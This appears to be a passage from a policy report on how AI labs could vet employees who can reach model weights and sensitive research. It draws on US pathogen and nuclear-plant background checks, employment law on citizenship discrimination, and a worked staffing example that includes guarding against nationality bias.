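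The US government already requires checks on many private employees who hold no clearance. Two of the best-established systems cover people who work with dangerous pathogens and people who work at nuclear power plants.

| | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Anyone who could get hold of a listed pathogen or toxin | Anyone who enters protected areas without an escort |
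| What the check covers | Federal records of crime, terrorism, immigration status and other fixed grounds for refusal | Work, military, criminal, credit and education history, references, drugs, alcohol and psychology |
| Who decides | The government, though the employer can also refuse access | The plant's operator |
| How long it takes | Routinely 45 days or less in 2005 | The rule sets no deadline |
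| Foreign citizens | Can pass, with an exception for some countries | Can pass |
| After approval | Alerts about new arrests, and renewal at least every three years | Observation by supervisors and random drug tests |

The pathogen rules depend on a person's access rather than their job title, so a cleaner or a computer technician may need approval. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, people without approval can enter a room only if an approved colleague escorts them or the laboratory has secured or removed the pathogens.

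The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches its records for a fixed list of disqualifications, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Officials may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of acting for a foreign power. A researcher on a visa can pass unless she is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, and a green card removes even that bar. China is not on that list, so a Chinese researcher could in principle get approval to work with anthrax, although she could not hold a security clearance.

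The check is cheap and fairly quick. The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024) puts the average cost at about $266 and estimates that the form takes 45 minutes to complete. The 45-day figure comes from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), so it may be out of date. It is less than a quarter of the 197 days that a first Secret clearance took for industry employees in 2026. An approved researcher can also start at another registered laboratory without a new check.

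The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few people. According to its report for 2024, 8,902 people had approval at the end of the year. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, and six had disqualifying convictions. Four people appealed, and all lost. The low refusal rate does not show how well the check works, because people who know they would fail have little reason to apply.

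A search of official records can miss serious warning signs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept working with anthrax for years after the FBI checks began in 2003, and he died in 2008 before he could be tried. He had described his mental troubles in emails to a colleague, which a database search would not find.

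Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must now also assess their own staff continuously. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* advises them to use a committee and to involve their legal, security and personnel departments. Vetting is therefore graded, with a quick government check for everyone and closer assessment by the employer where the pathogens are most dangerous.

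Nuclear regulators rely on the employer much more. The operator sends a worker's fingerprints to the FBI, receives any criminal record and decides whether to grant access, according to the NRC's *RG 5.95*. Supervisors must then watch for changes in behaviour that could suggest a worker is impaired, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization*. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires operators to verify a foreign worker's immigration status but does not require citizenship.

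The nuclear rules are also becoming more graded. A new type of reactor licence allows a lighter vetting programme if the operator shows that the possible consequences of an accident fall within a set limit. According to a regulatory filing on omb.report, the operator must assume in this analysis that its staff fail to contain the damage. AI regulators could similarly tie the depth of vetting to a written estimate of the harm a person could do, which an inspector could check.

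Neither system was built mainly to catch spies. An engineer with a clean record could pass both and decide three years later to sell training methods. An AI lab would have to add questions about foreign contacts, and assessing the answers requires much more judgement than searching for convictions. Both systems also have the force of law, while a lab that vets its staff voluntarily must work within ordinary employment law.

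### What employment law allows

The Immigration and Nationality Act bans employers from preferring citizens, but a researcher on a work visa generally cannot use that ban if a lab refuses to hire her because of her immigration status. An older civil rights law may help her, but courts disagree about whether it prohibits private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, including against visa holders. A lab that hired French researchers on visas but rejected Chinese ones would therefore take a serious legal risk. The act makes an exception for security requirements that the government imposes under a statute or executive order. A lab's own vetting policy does not qualify, and voluntary government help would probably not change that.

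Companies sometimes exclude more people than export law requires. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 it had refused to consider or hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had said that export law prevented it from hiring them, but the department said that export law treats them like citizens. A federal judge in Texas halted the case that November, after SpaceX argued that the administrative judges who would hear it held office unconstitutionally. Under the Trump administration, the department moved to drop the case in February 2025. No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law on citizenship discrimination, which still applies to other employers.

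Even a simple status check can lead to legal claims. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims about its export checks, which had required permanent residents to show foreign passports. A lab should therefore ask only for the evidence it needs to establish whether someone is a US person, and keep this check separate from the one on their right to work.

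California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act lets candidates see an outside investigator's report. This makes the deepest checks harder, because a candidate who is a spy could ask for the report. A lab can avoid some of the law's requirements by using its own investigators, though it must still generally give the candidate any public records they find. If the lab relied on a government agency's recommendation instead, the candidate would have little chance to challenge an error.

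A lab in California also cannot copy the government's questionnaire in full. State law generally stops employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. It also forbids credit checks for most jobs but allows them for people with access to trade secrets, so a lab could lawfully check the debts of an employee who looks after model weights, but perhaps not those of a receptionist.

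### A design for 3,000 employees

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees in the United States, of whom 2,100 are citizens, 300 are permanent residents and 600 are on work visas, the same mix as in the 5,000-person lab discussed earlier. The lab sorts its staff by what they could steal or misuse, and applies the same checks to contractors with the same access.

| | General staff | Research and testing staff | Weights and safeguards staff |
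|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,950 | 990 | 60 |
| What they can reach | Public models and ordinary business records | Unreleased models, training methods and weapons-related tests | Weights, or controls that could disable safeguards |
| Check before access | Identity, status and government lists | The same, plus an interview about foreign contacts, payments and outside work | The same, plus finances, references and a decision by three reviewers |
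| After approval | New list search every year | Logs of model use and a new review every two years | Two-person approval and a new review every year |
| Reviewers' time per person | 1 hour | 8 hours | 60 hours |
| People who need a closer look | Very few | 99 | 12 |
| People who lose this access | None | 10 | 2 |

The first round of checks would take about 13,500 hours, so eight full-time reviewers could finish it within a year. If they started with the 60 people who can access weights or safeguards, that group would take about 11 weeks. Existing employees could keep working during the checks, with the two-person rule already in force.

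Most of the 111 people who need a closer look would be loyal, because spies are rare. The reviewers would therefore ask for an explanation before deciding. The 12 people they turned down would move to less sensitive work, and each could appeal to someone outside the original review.

Export law would exclude a few more people from particular tasks. If 50 employees ran weapons-related tests and three of them were Chinese citizens on work visas, the lab would probably have to move those three, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. That would bring the number of people who lose some of their access to about 15. Even if reviewers turned down half of the people they looked at closely, only about 56 would lose access. A clearance requirement would shut out 900 of the lab's employees, and an export-law bar on foreign persons would shut out 600.

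### Keeping the top level small

Managers have reasons to move jobs to a higher level. A highly vetted employee is easier to assign to a new project, and a manager who underestimates a risk may be blamed for a leak. If the illustrative lab moved 240 people from the middle level to the top, the reviewers' work would almost double to about 26,000 hours. The number of top-level staff who need a closer look would rise from 12 to 60.

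The SL5 draft's building rules could cause this growth. They put every place where staff can use the model-development network inside a protected zone, which only people vetted to the highest level may enter without an escort. A lab would therefore have to vet hundreds of researchers to that level or escort them all day.

The higher levels of a graded vetting system do not inevitably grow. The share of registered institutions that hold the most dangerous pathogens has stayed around half since 2015, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. But the government decides which pathogens belong in that group, while an AI lab would set its own levels. A lab could limit growth by requiring managers to name the specific harm that justifies a higher level, and by lowering a person's level when they no longer need that access.

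Technical controls can also reduce the number of people who need the deepest vetting. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving people only the access their work requires, dividing critical tasks between teams and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on sensitive operations.

### When a small team shares its secrets

Access levels restrict files well but conversation badly. If two members of a 20-person team fail the deeper check, the lab must move them off the team, stop their colleagues from talking freely around them, or accept that the two will learn what the others know.

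Restricting conversation can also be dangerous. Donovan refers to the physicist Richard Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium. Officials had told workers there so little about the project that the workers did not know how to store the material safely. Feynman got permission to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures. Similarly, an AI safety tester who does not know how a model was trained could miss a serious fault.

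The best compromise is probably to vet everyone on a close-knit team for the most sensitive secret the team shares, and to keep such teams small. This is expensive for start-ups, where almost everybody may know everything. Donovan notes that small companies often cannot afford to vet their whole staff for access to protected government research. A 30-person AI company might need outside help, or could set a lower security target until its models became more dangerous.

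### Nationality as a shortcut

Reviewers could also turn a check on contacts back into a check on nationality, because almost anyone who grew up in China will have continuing contact with Chinese citizens, if only through phone calls to relatives. The arms-export rule presumes that employees with substantive contacts in certain countries might pass technology on. Reviewers also have a personal incentive to reject people, because they may be blamed for approving a spy but will rarely learn that a researcher they rejected was loyal.

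Suppose 150 of the illustrative lab's 990 research and testing staff grew up in China, and 120 of them regularly speak to relatives there. If reviewers treated those calls as grounds for refusal, 120 people would lose their access instead of about ten. The effect would be close to a ban by country of birth, even though the lab would still describe its policy as vetting based on contacts.

A better rule would be to judge a contact by what a foreign state could gain from it. A weekly call to a retired parent should worry reviewers less than a relative who works for an intelligence service, a payment the employee cannot explain or a relationship the employee has hidden. In doubtful cases, the lab could grant access but require a colleague to approve sensitive actions.

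A lab can test whether its reviewers follow this rule by giving them fictional files that differ only in the person's country of birth. The test would reveal bias much sooner than real refusals would, because a dozen cases a year are too few to show a reliable pattern. If a government agency helps with vetting but sends the lab only a recommendation, the lab's test would not reveal bias at the agency. An independent official with access to the full files would need to test the agency's decisions in the same way.
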